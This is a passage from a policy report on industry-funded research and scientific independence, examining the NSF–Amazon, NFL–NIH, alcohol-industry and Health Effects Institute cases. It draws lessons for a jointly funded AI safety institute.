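Amazon's influence on the choice of subject is harder to assess. NSF wrote that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", which a company selling such systems also wants. NSF expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science and every project to show "computational innovation". A team with a new method for reducing bias would easily meet these requirements, but a sociologist asking whether courts should use AI at all would not. Still, the call covered accountability and ways to detect bias in systems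 already in use, and NSF's computer scientists might have written much the same requirements without Amazon.

Before the first proposals were due, critics warned that Amazon and other leading AI companies were trying to sway the debate on fairness in their favour (AIwire, *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*, 2019). Amazon's name was in the programme's title, and its cloud business already served much of the federal government. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued that even without a vote on the awards, the company had technical and contractual means to promote the projects that suited it.

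NSF said that Amazon had no part in selection. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* also argued that companies can apply results quickly if researchers frame their questions around real data and systems. This is a good reason to involve companies, but it doesn't resolve the concern about the research agenda, because the questions that produce quickly usable results may not be the ones that most need independent study.

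The awards give little support to the critics' fears. According to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), the second round included projects on bias in hiring, fair use of AI in medicine, education, criminal justice and human services. Biased software can do serious harm in these areas, and a company that wanted to keep researchers away from awkward subjects would probably not have picked them. But outsiders could not easily see how much of each team's funding came from Amazon. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the agency's public list of awards shows only its own share of the money.

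In the last call, which closed in August 2021, NSF (2021) cut the size of each project to between $600,000 and $1 million to fit the expected demand and available funds. NSF and Amazon announced the final awards in 2022, and NSF has since archived the programme. It seems to have ended simply because the three-year commitment had run its term.

Amazon's contribution was less than a tenth of one percent of NSF's budget over those years, so the agency had little to fear from losing it. But the company paid for about half of the programme, so researchers who hoped for another round had much more reason than NSF to worry about Amazon's opinion.

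### Hardware from Nvidia

NSF's partnership with the chip maker Nvidia is much larger. In August 2025 they announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build open AI models for scientists. NSF was to provide $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, including computer systems and software. Nvidia benefits if scientists get used to working on its equipment, but has little to lose from any particular discovery they make with it.

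Amazon funded research on the faults of products like its own, so its exclusion from selection was very important. In the Nvidia partnership, the greater risk is dependence on the company's hardware. An AI safety programme could face both problems, because a developer may fund research on its own models and also supply the access and computing power the research needs.

### The football league and a critic

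The dispute between the National Football League (NFL) and NIH is a better test of what an agency can withstand than the Amazon case, because the NFL, unlike Amazon, saw its money go to a known opponent.

In 2012 the NFL promised $30 million for medical research, mainly on brain injuries. It gave the money through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that Congress created to raise private funds for the NIH. The gift was described as unrestricted, and the agreement gave the league no say in who received grants.

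Three years later, NIH awarded about $16 million for a study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Doctors could diagnose it only after death, and the study was meant to find ways of detecting it in living people. The lead researcher was Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the league's legal settlement with retired players. The league objected to his selection and did not pay for the study, so NIH used its own money.

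In May 2016, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a staff report accusing the league of trying to pressure NIH into taking the grant away from Stern. The staff found that NIH had protected its review process, but that NIH's foundation had not done enough to keep the league at a distance. The league rejected the accusation and said it had raised concerns about the study and a possible conflict of interest through the proper channels. According to AAMC's *House Energy and Commerce Leaders Ask HHS IG to Investigate NFL-NIH Research* (2016), four Republicans on the committee then questioned the report and asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. The report was therefore one party's account of the league's motives, but Stern did get the grant, without the league's money.

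Peer review stayed independent, but NIH did not control all the money because the league had handed over only part of what it promised. Although the gift was meant to be unrestricted, NIH had no practical way to spend the unpaid part on a study the league disliked. NIH could fund the study itself because it had a budget of about $30 billion a year, but doing so left $16 million less for other research.

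NIH let the agreement expire in August 2017 with more than half of the money unspent (KALW, 2017). The agency said it would still welcome a simple donation to its gift fund for research on sports medicine. That would be safer, since a donor cannot withhold money it has already given.

The NFL kept its commitment to spend the full $30 million on research, but it chose where the remaining $16.3 million went. It gave $7.65 million to the Defense Department for research on concussions among military cadets and college athletes, and the same amount to an existing 18-site, NIH-funded study of brain injuries. It also gave an unrestricted $2.25 million to the National Institute on Aging, of which $1 million was new money. These were respectable projects with government funding and peer review, but the league was now picking studies whose leaders it already knew, which the original agreement was supposed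 to prevent.

### Officials who went looking for money

In the moderate-drinking trial, the process went wrong before the call for applications. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* (2019) traces the trial to an internal proposal that staff at the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of NIH, wrote in June 2013. Researchers had argued for decades over whether a little alcohol protects the heart, and the staff believed only a randomised trial could settle the question. Their institute probably could not afford one, so they suggested industry money.

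The proposal contained strong safeguards on paper. The institute alone would control the design, the choice of lead investigator, the analysis and the publications. But the staff also proposed crediting all funding to NIH grants without naming the original source, because they worried that readers would trust the findings less if they knew alcohol companies had paid.

Under NIH's rules, its foundation should have approached donors. Instead, senior staff at the alcohol institute emailed company representatives and the future lead investigator before the foundation was involved, according to MDedge. They also hid important facts from colleagues. Scientific American reported that in 2014 several employees discussed not telling NIH administrators about a new paper that found moderate drinking harmful unless specifically asked.

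These contacts also gave the companies opportunities to try to influence the institute's other research. Mitchell and colleagues found that an executive from a spirits trade association had complained to a staff member about a study the institute was funding on whether privatising liquor sales leads people to drink more. An NIH working group also noticed that the institute had reduced its funding for some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy. The group thought such changes were normal over time, but Mitchell and colleagues want further investigation. If the institute did avoid subjects its donors disliked, the damage to its agenda would have been harder to detect than the flaws in a single trial.

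In July 2017 the institute's director, George Koob, told *The New York Times* that the money had "no strings attached" and that donors had no input into the study. That may have accurately described the formal agreement, but the companies had little need for formal input because they had already discussed the study's design.

The companies were to contribute $67.7 million and the institute $20 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). The trial had enrolled 105 of a planned 7,800 participants and used $4 million of public money by the time NIH suspended it, according to Begley and Joseph's *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (2018). In an announcement reprinted by DAIC (2018), NIH said that a small number of its employees had broken agency rules in soliciting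 the gifts.

The separation between the people who raised the money and those who planned the research failed as a safeguard, and peer review could not make up for the lead investigator's head start. Outside scrutiny eventually worked. Reporters obtained emails and travel records under freedom-of-information law, academics complained, and NIH's director ordered a review. A private foundation might never have had to release those emails.

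NIH issued stricter guidelines on outside money in December 2018. Officials now have to consider the risk to the agency's reputation, including the donor's mission and the size of the gift. A large donation from an AI developer for research on its own models would deserve close attention on both counts. The director also promised to look for other close relationships between NIH staff and industry, which is useful because the existing rule against soliciting gifts had not been enough.

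The companies do not bear all the blame. The scientists at the alcohol institute had a genuine question and no affordable way to answer it. NIH could resist the football league because it could pay for Stern's study itself, whereas the alcohol institute had to keep its donors interested or give up the trial. An agency's independence from a company therefore depends a good deal on whether it can afford the work alone.

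### When the agency has less money

Political pressure on NSF is a concern for any AI developer that channels money through it. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided $8.75 billion for 2026, slightly less than the year before. NSF also cancelled more than 1,000 existing grants in 2025, many of them for research on diversity or misinformation. A new programme on fairness in AI might struggle to survive a similar political review, even if its corporate partner wanted to keep it.

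Less public money also gives a partner more influence. Suppose a company and an agency each pay for half of a programme. If the agency halves its contribution, the company's share rises from 50 to 67 percent. If displeasing the company raises the chance of non-renewal by 30 points, as assumed earlier, the expected loss rises from 15 to 20 percent of the budget. The agency would also find it harder to replace the money if the company left, and its officials would have more reason to look for donors, as the alcohol institute's staff did.

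Agencies can reduce these risks by setting the subject of a call before they approach any company, and by collecting the whole contribution before they make the first award. They could also pay the company's share themselves, as part of a single grant, instead of letting the company deal with each winner separately. Amazon might have accepted these terms, since it had already agreed to stay out of selection, but a company that wanted regular contact with the researchers might not.

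### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems behave as their developers intend. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute and two British public funders, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (which also spends the research share of the gambling levy). OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, about a fifth of the £27 million then available. The institute sets the research agenda and chooses the projects with help from outside experts. Because several governments and a philanthropy also contribute, the project depends less on any one company than the drinking trial did. However, the institute relies on Anthropic and OpenAI to let it test their models before release, so it has a reason to stay on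 good terms with them regardless of how much they donate.

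## How the Health Effects Institute is built

The Health Effects Institute is a Boston non-profit that funds research on air pollution and health. It tries to avoid the alcohol institute's dependence on its donors by taking money from two sides with opposing interests. Car and engine makers are supposed to provide half of its core budget, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them, the other half.

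### The duty to test

In the 1970s EPA and the car makers fought over limits on exhaust fumes and the science behind them, including the first studies of carbon monoxide. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that it found to threaten public health, and to require the companies to test their emissions and show that their products did no such harm. As Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) point out in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, this put a heavy burden on the industry without giving EPA any more reason to trust the industry's research. Daniel Greenbaum, who became the institute's president in 1994, described the studies of that period as "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022).

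Charles Powers, a vice president of the diesel engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran EPA's office for vehicle pollution, pushed for an alternative. They took the idea to the heads of the large car companies, who discussed it with the head of EPA in 1978 and 1979. Henry Schacht, the chief executive of Cummins, proposed an independent body funded half by government and half by industry. His motto was "Facts are friendly!", according to *Science (and Engineering!) in Action* (Wall, 2023), a talk by a retired Cummins executive. Much of this history comes from people with ties to the institute. Powers helped write the workshop report, and Terry Keating, the EPA official who wrote its chapter on the institute, was later the contact for EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*.

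The companies had a reason to pay for research they didn't control, which bears on the worry that funders stop giving once they lose control. The law already required them to test their emissions. Running their own tests would also have cost money, and EPA might not have believed the results. An institute that EPA trusted could give them evidence they could not produce themselves, which is more than a blind fund offers its donors.

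The institute opened in 1980 with Archibald Cox as its chairman. Cox had been the Watergate special prosecutor until President Nixon had him dismissed, so he had a reputation for standing up to powerful people. The presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs joined him on the board. Cox stayed until 2001 and recommended the institute as a model for cooperation between government and the people it regulates.

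### The sponsors and the board

Each side began by paying about $3 million a year. The founding agreement had no provision for raising that sum, so the budget was still around $6 million two decades later. EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results* reports 28 contributing manufacturers. On average, each supplies less than 2 percent of the core budget, so an offended company can do little damage by leaving.

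Greenbaum (2012) told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that the head of EPA and the industry sponsors must both approve the board's members, and that no current employee of a sponsor can serve on it. Each side can therefore veto candidates, which probably favours eminent figures over outspoken critics of either the car industry or EPA. The board appoints the institute's expert committees without consulting the sponsors. Its chairman in 2025 was Richard Meserve, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

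A Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate Review Committee judges the results. Employees of sponsors cannot sit on either committee, and neither can scientists who have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field. Scientists who have received industry or EPA money are eligible, because Greenbaum thought that excluding them all would rule out some of the best experts. The members listed in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) all work at universities or have retired from them.

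The two committees have separate jobs because people who have picked a study and guided it for years may be reluctant to find fault with it. The Research Committee's involvement ends when the researchers hand in their final report, and the Review Committee has no part in a study before then.

The institute takes no position on policy, even when its findings point towards one. The board worried that if the institute once called for a stricter limit, readers might dismiss any later finding of harm as support for that position.

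### From call to published report

The institute held a competition to pick three teams to study whether air pollution does harm at low concentrations, which few studies had examined. The teams were to cover 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Francesca Dominici, a biostatistician at Harvard, led the American team. Under the institute's current rules, the Research Committee begins the process for a study like hers by defining the subject and issuing a public call for applications. Outside experts score the applications for scientific quality, and the committee then decides which applications would make a coherent programme. One call drew 45 letters of intent, from which the institute invited ten full proposals and funded five.

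The committee can ask for changes before it recommends a study. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Investigator Commitments* (2025), the committee may cut parts that are less relevant to the institute's aims, or ask for pollutant levels closer to those that people breathe. The board, which gives final approval, generally defers to the committee on the science and checks whether the selection was fair.

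The institute then signs a contract with the researchers' university. The contract gives the institute more control than an ordinary grant would. It usually runs for one year at a time, and the researchers report on their progress after five and ten months. The Research Committee uses the second report to decide whether to pay for another year, based on the quality of the work and whether the team has kept to its plan. For studies that involve human participants or could affect regulation, the institute also sends an outside auditor.

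When a study ends, the researchers must write a full report on all their analyses, including those that found nothing. The Review Committee sends the report to outside experts, and at least two biostatisticians examine it. The institute also has a contractual right to see the underlying data. The researchers can revise the report or dispute the reviewers' criticisms. The committee then decides whether to accept it and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, to which the researchers can reply. The institute publishes the report and commentary together for free, with a short summary for non-specialists.

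The duty to report everything addresses the problem of unpublished studies that Oostrom found in drug trials. However, the Health Effects Institute's *Final Report and Review Process* notes that the Review Committee has decided against publishing a report, though "only rarely". Researchers can also publish in journals, so the findings of a rejected report can still be published. They must send the institute a copy of each manuscript when they submit it, but do not need its permission.

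The institute also tries to make data available to other scientists, within limits. Anyone can download the pollution data and computer code behind the first part of Dominici's study, but they have to apply to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, for the health records.

### What the sponsors can still influence

The Health Effects Institute limits sponsors' control most firmly when it selects research to fund. Its *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors from reviewing applications, deciding on them or applying for money themselves. Their only influence is indirect, through the board members they approved. Publication is nearly as well protected, since neither EPA nor a car company can veto a report or delay it, as BP could at Berkeley.

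The safeguards on how studies are conducted have some gaps. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* states that sponsors have no part in overseeing research, but the conflict-of-interest policy allows their employees to join a laboratory visit if they have the most suitable expertise. EPA must also confirm that a study of human participants meets the agency's ethics rules before it can start. This is meant to protect the participants, but it also lets EPA delay a study, which the industry sponsors cannot do. Researchers meet the sponsors every year at the institute's conference and know who funds their work, so the institute relies on keeping sponsors out of decisions and does not use blinding.

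Sponsors have much more influence over the agenda. Every five years the institute draws up a research plan after consulting EPA, the companies, other officials, environmental groups and scientists. Sponsors can also comment on a draft of each call. EPA wrote in its description of a 2025 grant to the institute that the funded projects would address needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". The description is reproduced on HigherGov, a site that tracks federal spending.

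This influence goes back at least to 1985, when the institute commissioned papers on what scientists still needed to find out about car pollution. The authors presented their outlines at a meeting in Dearborn, Michigan, the home of Ford, where the sponsors were in the audience and could comment. *Project History and Organization* (Watson, 1988) lists nearly 50 reviewers, including three scientists from General Motors and Ford and one from EPA. The authors were free to recommend what they liked, but the companies had a chance to argue about priorities before any call went out.

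The institute has also faced criticism for listening to its sponsors too little. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report from Congress's audit office, found that EPA rated at least 44 percent of the institute's research as highly relevant to current policy, and suggested more dialogue to increase the number of relevant projects. In 1993 a National Academy of Sciences review praised the quality of the research but found it lacking in relevance and timeliness. It recommended a strategic plan and better relations with sponsors. Some of the sponsors' influence on the agenda is therefore deliberate. Regulators and engineers know which decisions are coming, and an institute that never consulted them might finish excellent research too late to inform those decisions.

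Having two sponsors with different interests limits how far either can steer the research plan. If the car makers want the institute to ignore a pollutant, EPA can ask for the plan to include it. A subject that neither sponsor raises is less likely to be studied, because the environmental groups and scientists whom the institute consults have no money to withdraw.

A research team's next year of funding depends on the Research Committee, so a car company cannot end a study because it dislikes the early results. The institute itself has no such protection from its sponsors, who renew their funding every five years, around the time they help set the new plan. Greenbaum saw this as a chance to refocus the research, but it also means the sponsors comment on the agenda just when the institute most needs their money.

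### Funders who disagree

The earlier calculation of renewal pressure shows why two opposed funders can protect research better than one. Suppose that a finding that exhaust is harmful raises the chance of the industry withdrawing its funding by 30 percentage points, and that a finding that it is harmless raises the chance of EPA withdrawing by the same amount. If each pays half the budget, either finding costs the institute an expected 15 percent of its budget (0.50 × 0.30), so it gains nothing by shading the result. If the industry were the only funder, a finding of harm would cost an expected 30 percent of the budget, and a finding of no harm would cost nothing.

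The protection weakens when the shares are unequal. In the year to June 2025, EPA's grants for the institute's air-pollution programme came to $2.2 million and industry contributions to about $5.3 million, 70 percent of the two combined. A finding of harm would then cost 21 percent of the budget and a finding of no harm 9 percent, giving the institute a reason to favour industry. The real probabilities are unknown, and the two sides may not react equally strongly, but the example shows why the institute's founders cared about balance.

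Guston and colleagues explain the institute's stability similarly. They call it a "boundary organization", a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. They argue that such a body survives by being useful to opposing authorities, and compare this to James Madison's idea that competing interests can check each other. At their workshop, they looked for bodies that fit this description and did not test whether these do better than others, so the theory is plausible and supported only by examples.

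Balanced funding doesn't protect the institute when both funders dislike the same result. If EPA had required a new exhaust filter and the companies had fitted it to millions of cars, neither would welcome a study showing that it didn't work. In the calculation above, such a study would cost the institute 30 percent of its budget.

It can also fail because a regulator's aims change. EPA filed its 2025 grant to the institute under three agency goals: clean air, restoring American energy dominance, and bringing back American car-making jobs. These are only administrative labels, and the grant still pays for independent research on health. But a regulator that puts car-making jobs first has less reason to insist on research that could hurt car makers. A joint institute for AI would face the same problem if its government sponsor mainly wanted the country's developers to stay ahead of foreign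 rivals. The government and industry sponsors might then both dislike a finding that justified delaying a new model.

A body that both sides respect can still lose its funding for other reasons. Guston and colleagues compare the institute to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. Democrats and Republicans shared control of the office's board, and it earned a reputation for neutrality by writing reports that either party could use. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed it, mainly to show that Congress was serious about cutting spending.

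## What the Health Effects Institute's record shows

The Health Effects Institute's rules keep its sponsors out of most decisions about its research. The test of those rules is what the institute publishes when a finding could cost a sponsor a lot of money.

### An early verdict

In 1986 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the institute's organisation, internal controls, research quality, success in reducing disputes and value for money. It found that officials at both EPA and the car companies considered the research credible, objective and of high quality. EPA got two dollars' worth of research for every federal dollar, and GAO saw no reason to stop the funding.

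By then the institute had finished only 4 of its 49 projects, so the officials were mostly judging its people and procedures. The sponsors had also had few findings to argue over, but the institute faced a much harder test in 1997.

### Checking the Six Cities study

In 1993 Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues published a study of 8,111 adults in six American cities, whom they had followed for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The researchers linked the difference to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. Two years later, in a study of more than 550,000 adults enrolled by the American Cancer Society, the gap between the most and least polluted cities was 17 percent.

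The EPA relied partly on these studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Critics suspected that smoking, lack of exercise or poor measurements explained the results, and wanted the raw data. When Dockery went to Washington to explain that Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality, he met protesters in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" The protesters worked for an industry-backed group, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*.

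Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists pressed EPA over the data, and EPA pressed Harvard and the Cancer Society. In April 1997 Harvard asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later added its own study. The institutions whose work was in doubt made the formal request, though largely under pressure from the studies' opponents.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute kept the original researchers and their critics at arm's length. Its board appointed nine experts, led by a former director of the National Cancer Institute, to oversee the project. Nobody who had worked on the two studies could serve, but people who had spoken publicly about the new limits were not automatically excluded. An advisory board with members from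 industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations commented on the plans, and both the original researchers and their critics attended a workshop on what to test.

Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts checked whether the leading candidates had close ties to the original researchers, had done research meant to promote a position on the limits, or had helped write EPA's review of the science. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Under a written agreement, the original researchers kept ownership of their data, and Krewski's team had to store it securely and return or destroy it afterwards. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments with the final report, but took no part in the reanalysis.

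Auditors first compared a sample of the data with the original records and found a few errors, none of which made a material difference. Krewski's team then repeated the calculations and put the increase in death rates at 28 percent for the Six Cities study and 18 percent for the Cancer Society study, very close to the original figures.

Next the team tested whether the link would disappear under other reasonable assumptions. It added factors that the published analyses had left out, such as physical activity and marital status. It also built its own set of pollution measurements for the Cancer Society study, because it could not audit the originals. The link remained almost unchanged in these tests.

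Other tests weakened the link between particles and death rates. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, and the estimates fell when the team allowed for this. They also fell when the team included sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that was linked to higher death rates. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team allowed for the general decline in particles over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The institute's reviewers agreed with the team that more than one pollutant might be responsible. They added that the correction for neighbouring cities may have been too strong for fine particles, and that no single study of this kind can establish a cause.

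The result mainly hurt industry, including the institute's own sponsors, because companies could no longer argue that nobody outside the original teams had checked the numbers. The sulphur dioxide finding helped car makers somewhat, since most of that gas came from power stations, but the main conclusion supported limits that would cost them money. Ford, General Motors and Toyota were still among the sponsors 25 years later, which is strong evidence that the institute can survive publishing something its funders dislike.

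The argument continued after the reanalysis. *The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News opinion column, attacked the original data using details from the reanalysis, such as a result that seemed to put healthy people at greater risk than sick ones. By publishing such details, the institute let critics keep looking for flaws, but it could not make them accept the conclusion.

The institute's later studies, including Francesca Dominici's study of 68 million Americans, examined whether air pollution does harm even at levels within the legal limits, which would give regulators a reason to tighten those limits. The American, Canadian and European teams all found higher death rates linked to fine particles at concentrations below the limits of the time. Harvard researchers have also rechecked the Six Cities findings and reaffirmed them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact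 on U.S. mortality rates*, but sceptics have more reason to trust a check by outsiders.

### An error in a study of 90 cities

The institute also paid for a Johns Hopkins University study of how deaths in 90 American cities rose and fell with daily pollution. The researchers estimated that deaths rose by 0.41 percent for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air.

In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins and Health Canada found that the statistical software, which worked by repeated approximation, stopped too soon under its default settings. With stricter settings, the estimate fell to 0.27 percent. A different type of model gave 0.21 percent, about half the original figure.

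Greenbaum described the new results in a letter in May 2002, and the Los Angeles Times reported them two weeks later in *Air Pollution Deaths Overstated, Study Finds* (2002). Because many other studies had used the same kind of model, the Health Effects Institute arranged new analyses of its own study and of others that EPA selected. It published them all with reviewers' commentaries in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003).

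This time the result embarrassed EPA and helped industry. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper for hauliers, ran the story under the headline *EPA Admits Findings Faulty* and suggested that it could further delay the limits on fine particles. An institute that favoured EPA would have had good reason to keep the correction quiet, just as one that favoured industry would have had reason to bury the Six Cities result. But the institute's reviewers deserve no credit for finding the error, because they had approved the original study.

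The Health Effects Institute says it has funded more than 390 projects, and these cases are among the best known. They show that the institute can publish results that hurt either side, but they can't rule out a smaller, consistent bias. A better test would compare its studies with company-funded and EPA-funded studies of the same pollutants.

### Slowness, delay and silence

The Six Cities reanalysis took more than three years, and the institute already had a reputation for lateness. Greenbaum responds that the institute was never meant to replace the research that EPA and NIH fund directly, and he told Congress that its design suits the most critical and controversial questions. Three years is reasonable for a study that will influence air-quality rules for decades, but the institute's methods are poorly suited to urgent decisions.

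Companies can also demand a reanalysis simply to gain time, though in this case lawsuits probably caused more delay than the reanalysis did. EPA adopted its limits in 1997 without waiting for Krewski's results, and the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Trucking Associations sued. The Supreme Court rejected most of their objections in 2001, but the limits had not taken effect by June 2002.

The delay a reanalysis can cause depends partly on the law. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes a 1976 ruling in which a federal appeals court allowed EPA to restrict industry without being certain of harm. A regulator with this power can act on the first good study and change the rule if a later reanalysis doesn't support the study. If the law demanded certainty, companies could postpone every rule by asking for another reanalysis.

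A related worry is that readers could easily take one of the institute's diesel exhaust studies as reassurance about the older engines still on the road, although its result applies only to newer ones. In the study, rats breathed exhaust from a newer, cleaner engine for much of their lives and developed only mild lung effects, with no increase in cancer. According to *The Little Engine That Could*, published by AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, the institute "trumpeted" the report on its website in January 2015.

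Pusateri and Shrader-Frechette (2015) argue that American regulators demand too much evidence before classing diesel particles as a hazardous air pollutant, and that the delay allows 21,000 avoidable deaths a year. Their complaint is mainly about regulators' standards of proof, and regulators did act on diesel in other ways. Wall, the retired Cummins executive, notes that the institute was gathering evidence in the late 1980s that diesel exhaust could cause mutations and possibly cancer. In 1990 EPA sharply cut the particles that new heavy diesel engines could emit, and in 2000 it cut the limit by another 90 percent. Years of research therefore did not stop EPA from imposing costly limits on the institute's sponsors, though these rules don't answer the objection about older engines.

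Another complaint is that the institute can confirm a danger but decline to say what governments should do about it. Guston and colleagues point out, however, that the Review Committee's published critiques cover what a study means for regulation as well as its scientific quality. This gives officials some help without committing the institute to a particular limit.

The institute is harder to defend against the charge that sponsors influence its agenda. The low-pollution studies are good evidence against influence by car makers, who had little to gain from them. But EPA had a use for the results, so the studies do not show that the institute would pursue a question that neither sponsor wanted studied.

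### The 2025 accounts

The institute's design depends on EPA and industry contributing equally, but its funding has moved away from an even split. EPA's grants for the core air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, while industry contributions stayed near $5.3 million. EPA's share of the combined total therefore fell from 45 to 30 percent.

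EPA's total payments to the Health Effects Institute rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million, according to the institute's accounts, because the agency's contracts for energy research grew from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. Some of the fall in grants may be due to timing, since EPA made a new grant in 2025 as the institute began its next five-year plan. Still, money for energy research does not restore the balance in the air-pollution programme.

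The institute also has small reserves. It spent $15.7 million in the year to June 2025 and took in $13.3 million, its second deficit in a row of more than $2 million. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, and donors had restricted the use of all but $2.1 million of that. The unrestricted $2.1 million would not cover another deficit of the same size, so the institute would struggle if either sponsor left.

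In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences advised the institute to find sponsors outside the car industry and be less strict about balance. This would make the institute less likely to run out of money but weaken the protection of having two opposed sponsors. A strict matching rule would keep that protection but could leave the institute short of money. If in 2025 it had accepted only as much from industry as EPA gave, it would have turned away $3 million and had about $4.4 million for its core programme instead of $7.5 million.

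EPA has since become a less dependable partner. The Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by 55 percent and the House of Representatives proposed cutting it by 23 percent, but Congress avoided cuts on that scale, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. EPA has also closed its research office, which former staff criticize in Environmental Protection Network's *House FY27 EPA Funding Bill Would Cut Public Health Protections*. The office did congressionally required research on air pollution and health (National Environmental Health Association, 2026). EPA may therefore need the institute more than before, or it may simply want less research.

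The Health Effects Institute was still operating normally in November 2026, when it was inviting early-career scientists to apply for three years of research funding and planning its next annual conference (Health Effects Institute, 2026).

### Imitations

Charles Powers, who helped found the institute, tried a similar idea in California. Proposition 65, a 1986 state law, requires companies to warn consumers about toxic chemicals in their products unless evidence shows that the chemicals pose no significant risk. Companies therefore had a reason to pay for credible evidence, as car makers did after 1977. Phillips reports in *Ex-EPA Official Heads New Institute On Health Risks* that Powers put together the Institute for Evaluating Health Risks, headed by a former EPA official.

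The new institute took industry money and promised to be independent of its funders. The law created a similar demand for evidence, but the institute had no opposing sponsor to balance industry. Its researchers, like the charities funded by gambling companies, had to rely on the companies to keep paying after an unwelcome result.

The Health Effects Institute has also extended its model to oil and gas production, and its energy programme published its first research reports in 2025. A team in Colorado found that the state's rule of 2,000 feet between wells and homes helps keep residents' exposure below levels of concern. Another team found that oil and gas operations were the main source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. A third found small increases in barium and strontium in parts of Pennsylvania, linked to leaks or spills.

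Only the first of these findings favours drillers, so the programme has made a promising start. But these studies measure people's exposure, and companies have more to fear from research on whether that exposure makes people ill. The programme has not yet faced a dispute as serious as the one over the Six Cities study.

### What an AI version would need

Frontier AI developers would need a legal duty, like the one Congress placed on car makers in 1977, to produce evidence about specified dangers, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Without that duty, a developer could leave a joint institute as soon as a study produced unfavourable results. The duty need not come with the threat of a ban, since the prospect of a warning label under Proposition 65 was enough to make companies want evidence. But the law would have to accept the institute's research as meeting the duty,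 or developers would have to pay for the same work twice.

The public sponsor would need both money and authority. The UK AI Security Institute has money but needs developers' permission to test their models before release. The EPA could set binding limits, so car makers had much more reason to care whether it believed their evidence. An AI agency that could restrict a model's release would have similar leverage.

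Matching the developers' money could be expensive. At the bottom of the range Koivula and Tlaie suggest for their assessment fund, five developers would contribute a total of $50 million a year. Matching that would take more than half of the UK institute's present budget. Their pooled fund would not need matching public money. A joint institute could keep the balance by capping industry's contribution at whatever the government pays, but it would then have a smaller budget when public money is short.

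The institute would also need questions that research can settle. The Six Cities dispute suited a reanalysis because both sides could agree on what counted as a death, and Krewski's team could rerun the calculation. A trial of whether a model helps novices do better at a dangerous laboratory task could be similar. Whether a future model will deceive its developers is much harder to settle, because researchers can't yet test that model and may disagree about what they can infer from today's models.

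EPA had similar trouble in its early years. Jasanoff describes how it often had to choose between methods before scientists had agreed on one, for example when measuring how much ozone people breathe in during exercise. Critics could then present its technical choices as political. A joint AI institute might be most useful early on if it worked on methods, getting developers and regulators to agree on what a test measures before anyone knows which models will fail it.

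An AI safety institute would have to work faster than the Health Effects Institute. A three-year reanalysis of one AI model would probably end long after the developer had replaced that model. The AI institute could keep expert teams under contract and agree on test plans in advance. It could then reserve longer studies for questions that outlast a single model, such as whether a type of safeguard works.

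Finally, researchers would need access to the models and to developers' records. The Six Cities agreement is a useful precedent because it let outsiders check confidential data without giving the data's owners a veto over the findings. But Harvard had used federal money for its study, and EPA and Congress were pressing it to open its files. A developer that has paid for its own model has less reason to agree, so the legal duty to produce evidence would probably have to include a duty to give the institute's researchers access.

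## Endowments and fixed sums from tobacco companies and BP

Every five years, the Health Effects Institute has to persuade its sponsors to renew their funding. An endowment would free the institute from this, because a company that dislikes what researchers publish can't withhold money it has already given.

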